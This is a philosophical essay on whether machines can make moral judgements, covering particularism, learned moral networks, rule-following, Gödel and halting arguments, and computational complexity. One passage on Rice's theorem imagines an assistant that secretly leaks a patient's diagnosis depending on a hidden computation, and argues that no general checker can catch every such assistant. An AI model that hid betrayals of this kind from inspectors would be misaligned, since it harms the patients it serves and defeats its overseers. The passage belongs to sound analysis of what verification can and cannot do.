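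Promises can work like this too. Suppose the patient's son visits one evening and asks the carer to promise not to tell his sister he has been. He says he is planning a party for her, and the carer promises. Later the carer learns that there is no party, and that he comes in the evenings because that is when his father is confused enough to sign cheques. When his sister asks whether anyone has visited, the carer should tell her.

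The carer owes the son nothing for breaking her promise. If the promise still counted and something more important outweighed it, she would owe him something, perhaps an apology, as she would owe one to a friend she had kept waiting because a neighbour needed an ambulance. So her promise to keep quiet is a reason for silence in the father's case but no reason at all in the son's.

The rule could say that people must keep their promises unless someone obtained them by deception, but this exception seems too broad. Suppose the father told the carer he wanted his daughter to finish her exams before she heard the news, when really he couldn't face her pity. He deceived the carer, yet most people would think she is still bound by her promise. Perhaps deception cancels a promise only if the person who made it would have refused had they known the truth. But if the carer has no patience with pride,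 she would have refused the father too had she known his real reason, and it is not clear that this frees her.

Particularists expect every such repair to fail somewhere. Berker (2007) says in *Particular Reasons* that they think no one can state in finite terms when a fact gives someone a reason or how the reasons in a case combine. The examples make this plausible but can't prove it, because a list might be finite even if people had failed three hundred times to complete it.

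### Principles with exceptions

Generalists, who think morality is best understood in terms of principles, can accept most of these examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes their reply that the right principle was always "killing is wrong except in self-defence", rather than "killing is wrong". Particularists answer that even when such a principle gives the right verdict, the features of the case make the act right or wrong, not the principle. They may be right, but this doesn't help to show that a machine would get the verdict wrong.

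The philosopher Brad Hooker argues that particularism would not follow even if reasons did depend on context in the way Dancy describes, because a principle can include that dependence. For example, "A promise counts unless someone obtained it to hide a wrong" is a general principle, even though it makes the force of a promise vary from case to case.

Other generalists hold that a principle identifies something that counts for or against an act, without settling whether the act is right overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls these principles contributory, as opposed to absolute. On the absolute reading of "breaking promises is wrong", breaking a promise is always wrong overall. On the contributory reading, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but the act may still be right because it is kind. W. D. Ross based his theory on about six basic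 duties of this contributory kind, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs and not harming people. He would have to say that the promise to the son either still counts a little or was never a real promise.

These duties are hard to program because they conflict, and Ross left it to judgement to resolve the conflicts. Furlan describes attempts to resolve them by ranking principles, so that people must completely satisfy the highest before considering the next. The bioethicist Tristram Engelhardt, for example, ranks respect for people's autonomy above doing them good. A machine could easily apply this ranking. But if autonomy requires keeping a patient's illness secret, the machine would not tell his pregnant daughter about it, even if the illness was hereditary and telling her might save her child. This is the kind of result McDowell predicted.

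Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge instead favour hedged principles, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Principled Ethics* describes them. A hedged principle about promises might be that a promise counts unless something about the case explains why it doesn't. This is true of both the father and the son. But it is nearly useless as an instruction, because a machine would have to recognise what cancels a promise in order to follow it, and a machine that could do that would not need it.

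### From uncodifiability to machines

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used uncodifiability against machines in a 2015 paper about autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reconstructs the argument, which applies equally well to an assistant program in a hospital:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
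2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser don't say what moral judgement takes instead, but they mention consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust principles and particular judgements until they fit together. They think no programmed machine could have any of these. They accept that they might be wrong, but say that if they are right, their claims hold "for future iterations of AI into perpetuity".

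They focus mostly on the second premise. Their case for the limits of computers relies on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of discrete instructions could never capture people's tacit knowledge. Dreyfus was mainly attacking programs with handwritten rules. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that machine learning works differently, because the programmer supplies a procedure for learning from examples rather than moral principles.

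A very small network shows how this is possible. Let *P* be 1 if the carer made a promise and 0 if she didn't, let *D* be 1 if someone tricked her into it to hide a wrong, and let *F* be 1 if the person asking is frightened. One unit computes max(0, *P* − *D*), meaning *P* − *D* or zero, whichever is larger. The network's output is

2 × max(0, *P* − *D*) − *F*,

and it recommends silence if the output is positive. When the frightened daughter asks about the diagnosis, *P* = 1, *D* = 0 and *F* = 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 and the carer should keep quiet. When she asks about her brother's visits, *D* is 1 as well. The output is then 0 − 1 = −1, and the carer should tell her. The promise adds 2 in one case and nothing in the other, which is exactly the behaviour that Dancy pointed out.

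We can easily read this network as a principle with an exception, but we can't read a language model that way because it has billions of weights. The model computes some function from descriptions of cases to verdicts. No one has written that function down as a set of principles, and perhaps no one could.

The argument therefore depends on what "codifiable" means. If it means that people could state the principles and follow them, a machine can work even when moral judgement is not codifiable, and the first premise is false. If it means only that some finite program would give the right verdicts, the first premise is true, but McDowell and Dancy have not supported the second premise. Their examples show that short lists of principles fail, not that a program containing billions of numbers would. The carer also has a finite brain, and she copes with the son's promise. Whether some problems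 are beyond every finite program is a question for the theory of computation.

Particularists could make the stronger claim that moral cases have no pattern to learn. A talk abstract from IPM, a research institute in Tehran, argues that the more radical forms of particularism would rule out machines that learn from examples as well as machines with explicit rules. But if the cases had no pattern, it is hard to see how children could learn from them either. Dancy's critics raised this objection. He replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that learning a moral concept from examples doesn't require the kind of similarity that only a generalist can accept. He also suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn from old cases and judge new ones without principles.

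### Early moral networks and language models

Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion and built such networks. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini 2013) describes one with eight input units, 24 hidden units, one output unit and 24 units that served as a working memory. Each case describes Jack or Jill killing the other or allowing the other to die, usually with some motives or consequences. Guarini trained the network to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" was impermissible, but killing in self-defence to save many innocent people was permissible.

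Guarini then looked at how the hidden units represented all 326 training and test cases. One case was modelled on abortion after rape. In it, Jill kills Jack to escape a burden that someone has imposed on her, and is spared nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as he had trained it to. But by a measure of distance that allows for how spread out each group is, its internal representation of the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. The killing determined the classification, while the other features still moved the representation towards the permissible group.

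Guarini concludes that the network had implicit contributory standards, much like W. D. Ross's duties, although nobody had programmed them in. So the kind of system Dancy hoped would work without principles seems to have developed something like them. Guarini's earlier paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises similar doubts about Dancy's suggestion, using the idea of a "surveyable" standard, meaning one of limited length and complexity. The evidence is slight, because the network was tiny and Guarini had already chosen the features and the correct answers. With different training cases, a network might have learned to treat promises as the three-input example does.

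Language models have removed some of these limitations. They read a case in ordinary words, so nobody has to decide in advance which details matter, such as motives or visiting hours. A user can describe the son's visits, mention the cheques afterwards, and ask whether the promise still holds. Guarini's network also couldn't state reasons, and he distinguished the reasons implicit in its classifications from those that people state and argue about. Language models do state reasons, but these may not be what produced the verdict.

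The argument of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser now looks weak as a prediction that machines could never handle uncodified cases. How well models handle them is an empirical question. The argument can still be read as claiming that a machine which gets such cases right isn't judging, but that claim has to rest on consciousness or something else the machine lacks.

### Gaps that other truths don't fill

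A model that learns from examples is still limited to the ones it gets, and these contain gaps and mistakes. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) starts from a reason for optimism that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave in 2024. He described a "relatively simple web of truth" that lies don't fit into. If truths are connected like this, a model can infer what its data leave out and identify what must be false.

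Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A grid of nine cells contains a single x:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | |
| Row 2 | x | | |
| Row 3 | | | |

Rescher lists seven truths about it:

1. There is exactly one x.
2. It is not in the first row.
3. It is not in the third row.
4. It is not in the second column.
5. It is not in the third column.
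6. It is not on a diagonal.
7. It is not in column 3, row 2.

If someone deletes truth 5, it can be recovered from the others. The third column has three cells, and truth 2 rules out the top one, truth 7 the middle one and truth 3 the bottom one, so the x is not in the third column, which is truth 5. Truth 2 can be recovered too. Without it, truths 3, 4 and 5 leave only the top two cells of the first column, and the top one is on a diagonal.

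Moral truths may not be connected in this way. Queloz draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that some values inevitably conflict with others and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. Suppose a model has learned that the carer's promise counts against telling the pregnant daughter and that the risk to her child counts in favour. If its data don't indicate which matters more in this case, the model can't deduce the answer from these two truths the way it could deduce the position of the x.

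It also can't rely on conflicts between moral beliefs to reveal mistakes. Someone who believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that Prague is west of Paris has to give up one belief. But a carer who believes that she ought to keep her promise and that she ought to warn the daughter may be right about both, even if she can't do both. Whichever she does, she will regret not doing the other, and perhaps have a reason to apologise.

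Queloz considers a model called Kaleido, which researchers designed to represent such conflicts. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred considerations, keeps the relevant ones, and scores how relevant each is and which way it counts. But its training data came from an older language model, GPT-4, so a relevance score mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 was to mention that value. Queloz thinks that Kaleido can usefully remind people of things they had overlooked, but that, like GPT-4, it can't use the coherence of moral truth to go beyond its data.

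Queloz probably exaggerates how disordered moral truths are. A promise can count against telling while a risk counts in favour, and the two truths are consistent, just as a house can be cheap and ugly. We lack only a formula for weighing them. Moral truths also have some structure, since cases that differ only in irrelevant ways must get the same verdict. Guarini points out that people change their minds when they can't explain why they treat two similar cases differently. A model could fill some gaps in the same way. Queloz himself says only that moral truths are partly unsystematic and that this makes them harder, but not impossible, to model.

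People can't deduce the answer either. Queloz replies that they don't have to, because "What should I do?" can mean two things. It can mean "What do the relevant considerations favour?", which an adviser might answer. It can also mean "What am I to do, given all that?", which remains open even after the adviser has spoken. The carer has to decide what matters most to her, and may learn something about herself by doing so. This resembles Sparrow's claim that a dilemma belongs to the person who faces it, but Queloz thinks the agent's part grows as values conflict more.

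Some philosophers have proposed training a moral adviser on each user's own values. Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues that the personal nature of practical decisions counts against personalised advisers and in favour of general ones. One reason to agree is that an adviser trained on the carer's past choices would tend to recommend what she would have done last year, and make it harder for her to find that she now cares more about something else. Queloz (2025), who also thinks practical decisions are personal, develops Leuenberger's point in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, but adds that the disorder of moral truth limits general advisers too.

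The exchange is about how much people should leave to an adviser. A wise friend can't make the carer's decision for her either, but we don't conclude that the friend doesn't understand promises. So even if Queloz is right about whose decision it is, a machine might still grasp the considerations on both sides.

### Which rule someone is following

All this assumes that there is a fact about which rule someone follows. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke described a sceptic who doubts it even for addition. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone now asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

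- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

All your past answers fit both plus and quus. For instance, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if you meant quus, you should now say 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you shows that you meant plus.

If you say that you learned to add by counting two heaps of stones together, the sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. Having been disposed to answer 125 doesn't settle what you meant either, because a disposition shows what you would say, not what you ought to say to be faithful to what you meant. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime.

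The same puzzle arises for moral rules. Suppose the carer has kept the secrets of hundreds of patients, none of them older than 93. She says she follows the rule of confidentiality. The sceptic suggests she follows quonfidentiality, which requires her to keep the secrets of patients aged 93 or younger but to tell an older patient's secrets to the first relative who asks. Everything she has done fits both rules, but they require different things when a 94-year-old patient tells her a secret.

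The same question arises for the assistant program, since its training contained a finite number of examples. Researchers could test it on a case with a 94-year-old patient. If it told the daughter, they would say it had made a mistake, but the sceptic could say that it had correctly applied quonfidentiality. Kripke similarly argued that whether a calculating machine has malfunctioned depends on which function it is supposed to compute, and that this can't be determined from its parts alone. People normally appeal to what the designer intended, but the designers of a language model never wrote down a rule about secrets.

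David Lewis's answer is that some functions are more natural than others, and that people mean the natural one unless something indicates otherwise. This deals well with quus and with the age limit of 93. It helps less with disputed moral cases. For example, a rule of confidentiality that ends when the patient dies is not obviously more or less natural than one that continues after death.

Kripke answered that no fact about an individual settles whether she means plus, and that people count her as meaning it if her answers agree well enough with theirs. A machine could then count too if its answers agreed. But agreement is a poor standard in ethics, because someone who applied "treat people with respect" to slaves when her neighbours didn't was following the rule better than they were.

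### Whether determinate thought is physical

The philosopher James Ross (not W. D. Ross, who proposed the theory of duties) drew a stronger conclusion in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). He argued that some human thinking is determinate, because people who add really are adding and not quadding. He also argued that no physical process is determinate in this way, because whatever it has done or would do fits several incompatible functions. He concluded that some human thinking is not a physical process. On this view, a calculator only simulates addition, and a machine that kept every secret would only simulate following the rule of confidentiality.

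A critic could deny that human thought is this determinate. Ross replied that the denial undermines itself, because an argument is valid only if it has a valid form. If nobody ever thinks in a determinate form, nobody reasons validly, including the critic. His reply is ingenious but not decisive, because the critic's reasoning could be reliable in every case she will ever meet even if nothing determines which function it would follow in cases far beyond them.

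The Catholic Church takes a similar view of machines, on broader grounds. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, follows Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing intellect, the inward grasp of truth, from reason, which proceeds step by step. It presents human intelligence as the activity of a whole person, with a body, relationships and a spiritual soul. It says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, and that only the human being, not the machine, is truly a moral agent. A message sent on behalf of Pope Leo XIV to an AI summit in Geneva that July repeats the point about moral discernment without the word "currently".

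Ross's argument counts against brains as much as against computers, so it gives this position no independent support. The carer's neurons have fired a finite number of times, and they sometimes misfire. If finite physical facts can't make it true that a machine follows confidentiality and not quonfidentiality, they can't make it true of her brain either. Ross accepted this and therefore concluded that thought has an immaterial part. Someone who believes that the carer judges with her brain alone can't use his argument to exclude machines.

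It is also unclear how being immaterial would help. Kripke considered the reply that meaning addition by "plus" is a special mental state unlike any other, and found it mysterious how a state in a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums. Calling the state immaterial doesn't explain this. And anyone who thinks an immaterial intellect can belong with a human brain needs a further argument to show that one couldn't belong with a machine. Catholics have such an argument, since they believe God creates each human soul directly, but it rests on theology and not on the nature of rules.

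## Checking whether moral judgement can be computed

The carer can see that her promise to the son doesn't bind her, even if nobody could write down every rule she is following. A computer may still be able to follow a rule that is too long for people to state. But mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems, whether people write it by hand or train it on examples, and however fast the computer is. If telling right from wrong were one of these problems, no machine could do it reliably.

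### Problems that no program can solve

Some programs halt and others run for ever. A program could try every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, and halt if it found that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem implies that this program never halts, which nobody could have discovered by running it.

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program would halt. Suppose that someone had written such a program, H. Given the text of any program and an input, H answers either "halts" or "runs for ever", and is always right. We could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and does the following:

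1. D uses H to find out whether that program would halt if someone gave it its own text as input.
2. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs for ever", D halts.

D can be given its own text as input. If D then halts, H must have output "runs for ever". If D runs for ever, H must have output "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

The theorem shows that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. It does not identify a particular program whose behaviour nobody could work out. For any one program, either a program that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "runs for ever" gives the right answer.

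Kurt Gödel had already proved a related theorem in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine could check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic fails to prove some true arithmetical statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* outlines the proof, in which Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "I am not provable in this system". If the system proved this statement, it would prove something false. So a system that proves only truths can't prove it, which makes the statement true. In his second theorem, Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

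### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used the first theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. Any machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system.
2. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person's mind is not that machine.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas answers that this makes it a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence that it can't produce.

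Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He prefers to state it in terms of programs. All the programs that take one number as input can be numbered C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. Suppose A is a procedure that mathematicians trust for showing that programs never halt. Given two numbers *q* and *n*, A halts only if C*q* never halts on input *n*. If *q* and *n* are always the same, A has in effect only one input, so it must be on the list, say as C*k*. Then running A on (*k*, *k*) is the same computation as running C*k* on *k*. If this computation halted, A would have shown that it never halts, which is a contradiction. So it never halts. We have just proved this, but A can't, because it would have to halt to do so.

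Penrose's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996) gives another version, about whether equations have whole-number solutions. For any procedure for answering such questions "which you know doesn't give you wrong answers", you can construct an equation that the procedure can't settle but that you know has no solution.

The argument depends on that proviso. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, points out that a formal system F can prove that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A person can prove this too, but neither can establish that the Gödel sentence is true without establishing that F is consistent. People may reasonably be confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but it is much less obvious that they could know this about whatever system describes their own mathematical reasoning.

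Penrose officially concludes only that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it never gives a false result. Chalmers accepts this but does not think it threatens artificial intelligence. If a sound system F captures our reasoning, he argues, we should expect to be unable to tell that F is sound, since F may be as complicated as the brain. Penrose had argued that we would recognise each of F's axioms as true and each of its rules as valid. Chalmers replies that F might simulate a whole brain, taking in a statement and outputting "yes" or "no", with no axioms or rules that anyone would recognise.

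The logician Solomon Feferman's assessment of Penrose's argument is useful because he too finds it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer. *Penrose's Gödelian argument* corrects several technical errors in Penrose's book. Feferman doesn't think the errors ruin the argument, but he says the argument does nothing to strengthen his own conviction. He also reports Gödel's more careful conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, though the theorem does not settle which.

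People have similar limits. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but nobody concludes that Lucas's mind works differently from everyone else's.

### Penrose's answers

Penrose (1996) argues that an algorithm too complicated for us to recognise as sound could hardly have come into existence. If it had evolved, it would have to be right about advanced mathematics that made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection must instead have favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. But selection could also have favoured a computational one. If engineers had built the algorithm, he says, they would know how they had built it. But the developers of a language model know how they trained it and still can't predict where it will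 go wrong.

Several critics objected that mathematicians make mistakes, which matters because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answers that people drop a contradiction once they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both sides of it. Penrose similarly holds that mistakes can be corrected, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians could perceive in principle. But a machine can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction, and an argument about an ideal mathematician who never errs doesn't show whether actual mathematicians are machines.

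Penrose's book also contains a second argument, which Chalmers considers better than the first. In outline:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. F is still sound if I add the assumption "I am F" to it. Call the larger system F′.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ can't prove this sentence. But F′ includes everything I can work out on the assumption that I am F, so it should be able to.
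5. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning.

This doesn't require anyone to inspect F and recognise it as sound. Chalmers instead blames the assumption that I know my own reasoning is sound, which leads to a contradiction even if I am not a computer. Let G be the sentence "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would believe something false. I know that I believe nothing false, so I know that I don't believe G. But that is what G states, so I do believe G. Chalmers concludes that our reasoning may be sound, but we can't know for certain that it is.

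Penrose replies that this paradox arises only for someone whose beliefs can be about anything. He restricts his argument to claims that a particular computation never halts, and G is not such a claim. He imagines a reasoner that is not a computer and that asserts that a computation never halts if and only if this is true. This reasoner can trust itself without contradiction.

The restriction avoids the paradox, but Penrose still has to assume that mathematicians, at least ideally, know for certain that they would never be wrong about such claims. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent computer with enough arithmetic couldn't prove this about itself. Anyone who thinks that people are computers will therefore deny that people can know it, and Penrose has no independent evidence that they can.

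### Proofs that machines have found

Besides the logical argument, many people have felt that mathematical discovery doesn't look like something a computer does. Feferman writes that mathematicians reach proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and only then have something a machine could check. He thinks machines can't discover proofs this way.

In 1996 EQP, a program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s. The conjecture is that three simple equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including Problem 6, which only five contestants fully solved. People translated the problems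 into the formal language of the proof checker Lean, and AlphaProof found proofs that Lean could check.

Feferman's remark now looks wrong. In principle, a program could find any provable theorem by listing every possible proof, but that would take far too long, so these systems must have searched much more selectively. A computation can either supply whatever insight such proofs require or do without it. Penrose also wrote in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently and intelligently as the robot mathematician he had invented for his book. Language models now routinely converse that well. He could say that they borrow their understanding from the people whose writing they learned from, but he could not say this of EQP, which learned from nobody's writing and had no earlier proof of the Robbins conjecture to copy.

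The proofs do not refute the argument from Gödel's theorem, because EQP and AlphaProof derive their results from fixed axioms by fixed rules, and Penrose never denied that a computer could in principle reach such results. His claim is about truths that lie outside any system we know to be sound. A machine can also state that the Gödel sentence for Lean's logic is true if that logic is consistent, and can then assume that it is consistent. It is no clearer whether the machine knows that the logic is consistent than whether we do.

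### What carries over to morality

In *Truth, Beauty and Goodness*, an interview by Why Are We Here, Penrose says he is happy to give goodness some kind of reality, along with truth and beauty, and denies that right and wrong are only a matter of what makes society run smoothly. He thinks that "morality is tied up with consciousness", because without conscious beings there would seem to be no morality. When an interviewer asks whether people discover that cruelty is wrong, as they discover that 1 + 1 = 2, he says he is trying to take a view like that. But he doesn't like to talk about these things, because they are much easier to get wrong than mathematics.

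These remarks don't show that moral insight is not computable, even if consciousness is not computable and morality is tied up with consciousness. Morality could be tied up with consciousness only in the sense that it is about conscious beings. Anaesthetics would be pointless if patients weren't conscious, yet a machine can calculate the dose. Penrose may mean that only a conscious being can recognise moral truths, as he believes of mathematical ones. He uses Gödel's theorem to argue for the mathematical claim, but in the interview he offers nothing similar for morality.

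Nobody has produced a moral truth that people can see and every program must miss. No single truth could meet that description, because a programmer could add it to a program once someone had stated it. Similarly, Gödel's theorem shows that each formal system it covers has an unprovable truth, but not that any one truth is unprovable in all of them. A sceptic about machines would need a class of moral questions that people answer reliably and that no single program could answer all correctly.

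The Gödelian method won't generate such a class by itself, because it starts from a procedure that people know to be sound. Nobody knows of a set of moral principles that never gives a wrong answer, and philosophers who deny that morality can be put into rules think there is none. Their denial is therefore hard to combine with Penrose's argument, though critics of machines might hope to use both.

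The opposite inference, from success in mathematics to success in ethics, is also weak. A proof checker can confirm that a mathematical argument is correct, whatever produced it, but no such checker exists for the claim that the carer owes the son nothing. People who disagree about that claim can't settle it by checking each other's reasoning line by line.

### A drone that never decides

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the halting theorem to moral reasoning by machines that infer their principles from experience. His example is a military drone that must choose between actions. The drone's reasoning might never end, and no "Moral Checking Machine" could tell in advance, for every moral question, whether the reasoning would end. He concludes that such machines can't reason morally as people do.

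The theorem does not support this conclusion. It rules out a checker that works for all programs, but many particular programs certainly halt. Engineers could give the drone ten seconds to decide and have it hold its fire if it has not decided. Passamonti also asserts without argument that a human operator would always decide. People usually do decide eventually, but often because they are tired or out of time, which is similar to having a timer, and a decision made in time can still be wrong.

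A better argument would describe moral questions that really are undecidable, meaning that no program answers all of them correctly. Suppose the patient, a retired programmer, writes out a program P for the carer and releases her from her promise on the condition that P will eventually halt. She may tell his daughter about the diagnosis if P halts, and otherwise she may not. There is one such case for every program P.

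If a machine M gave the right verdict in every case, anyone could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P.
2. Describe the carer's situation to M, with P as the program the patient wrote out.
3. If M answers that she may tell the daughter, P halts. If M answers that she may not, P runs for ever.

Turing proved that no program can do this for every P, so no program gives the right verdict in every moral case. The text of P and the patient's condition determine whether the carer may speak, so the example also shows that base facts can settle a moral question even when there is no general way to compute the answer from them.

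But the carer can't tell whether an arbitrary program halts either. Even if Penrose is right that people can outdo any procedure they know to be sound, it doesn't follow that they can solve the halting problem. She can sensibly run P and keep quiet unless it halts, but a machine could do the same. All the difficulty comes from the mathematics the patient put into his condition. Someone can fully understand what the carer has promised without knowing whether P halts.

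### Checking whether a machine is moral

A related worry is that nobody could check whether a machine is moral. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result about halting to properties of what a program computes. No checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose an assistant program secretly runs another program, P, and sends the diagnosis to the daughter if P halts. To find out whether this assistant will ever betray the patient, an inspector must find out whether P halts.

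In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to moral machines, because it covers only properties of a program's output, not of how the program works. He thinks a moral machine must also decide in time. He imagines a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose between going off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. A program that reached the right answer an hour later would not be moral, even though its output would match a moral program's. Fox concludes that whether a checker for moral machines is possible remains an open question.

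He is right about Rice's theorem, but requiring speed doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose that when the assistant gets a message *n* characters long, it first runs P for *n* steps, and reveals the diagnosis only if P halts within them. The assistant is never late, as long as the deadline leaves time for these extra steps. Yet it will betray the patient in reply to some message if and only if P halts, so no general checker can recognise every such assistant.

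This limit applies to inspectors who must accept any program and consider messages of any length. Engineers can instead build a program simple enough to prove things about, or test a more complicated one on a limited range of cases. The lack of a general checker also does not show that no machine is moral. Some carers are trustworthy even though hospitals have no infallible way to identify them.

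### Answers that take too long to compute

Many problems that a program could solve in principle would take too long in practice. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) distinguishes these from undecidable problems and introduces them with the example of a salad bar. A customer who judges each of 30 ingredients separately makes 30 judgements. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious alone and disgusting together. To be sure of the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination, and there are more than a billion.

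Moral choices can combine in the same way. It may be kind to tell the daughter that her father is dying if the carer will stay with her afterwards, and cruel if the carer then goes home. Suppose that over a week the carer faces 30 successive yes-or-no choices, such as whether to ring the son or to ask the patient again about his promise. Each choice doubles the number of possible courses of action, so there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. At one a second, she would need about 34 years to consider them all. A computer that considered a billion a second would need the following times:

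| Yes-or-no choices | Courses of action | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | About a second |
| 50 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60 salad ingredients at this speed, which is a slip, but the growth is alarming enough without it.

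These figures assume that the computer already has a record of how good every course of action would be. Stenseke makes the same generous assumption by imagining an oracle that reports the value of any plan in a single step. If the values have no pattern, the agent still has to check every plan, because any plan it skips might be the best. The number of plans grows even faster if the order of actions matters. Thirty actions can be put in about 2.7 × 10³² orders. But if the agent may perform at most two of the 30 actions, there are only 465 combinations, or 900 if order matters.

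Stenseke finds similar difficulties with predicting consequences, following general rules and learning from experience, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is convincing if perfection means always finding the best available action, but it rules out perfect people for the same reason. The carer can grasp her promise without comparing a billion ways of spending her week. Stenseke also notes that the worst case may not matter when there are few options, and that approximate methods are often much faster, although it can be hard to say how far from the best answer is acceptable in ethics.

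### Why people and machines need shortcuts

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe what any agent with limited resources has to give up. They call the number of people or groups that an agent distinguishes, plus the number of relations between them, the breadth of its moral reasoning. The depth is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. In their simplest model, reasoning with breadth *b* and depth *H* costs

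α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ,

where α, β and *p* are constants, and the agent must keep this within a fixed budget. If all three constants are 1 and the budget is 120, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead, since 10 + 10 × 11 = 120. An agent with a breadth of 40 can look only two steps ahead.

Kanwal and colleagues give an example about moderating an online community of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. The moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment, which fades slowly. The table shows how good each policy looks to planners who consider different numbers of steps, where numbers closer to zero are better:

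| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, which is a mistake in the long run. A planner that looks much further ahead but treats the connector and the extremists as a single group makes the same mistake, because it can't sanction the extremists alone. Both planners have the same values as one that gets the answer right, but a tester who saw only their verdicts might wrongly infer that their values were bad.

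Kanwal and colleagues reinterpret ethical theories as ways of reducing the calculation that moral judgement requires. Utilitarians consider many people but only add up their welfare. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably object, consider fewer people in more depth. Virtue ethicists rely on dispositions that people have already acquired, so people need little calculation when they decide. Rules reduce calculation by excluding options. If the carer's promise settles ten of her 30 choices, she has 1,048,576 courses of action left instead of more than a billion.

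This is a good explanation of why even a very powerful computer would need rules and habits. It is less neutral as an account of ethical theories than it looks. Kanwal and colleagues say they do not argue for any particular theory, but they measure every strategy by the total welfare it produces over time, roughly as a utilitarian would. Kant did not base the duty to keep promises on people's lack of time to calculate. If the promise were only a way to save effort, a machine with far more computing power than the carer would have less reason to keep it, and the patient would be unwise to confide in such a machine.

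## Testing what a system notices, says and does

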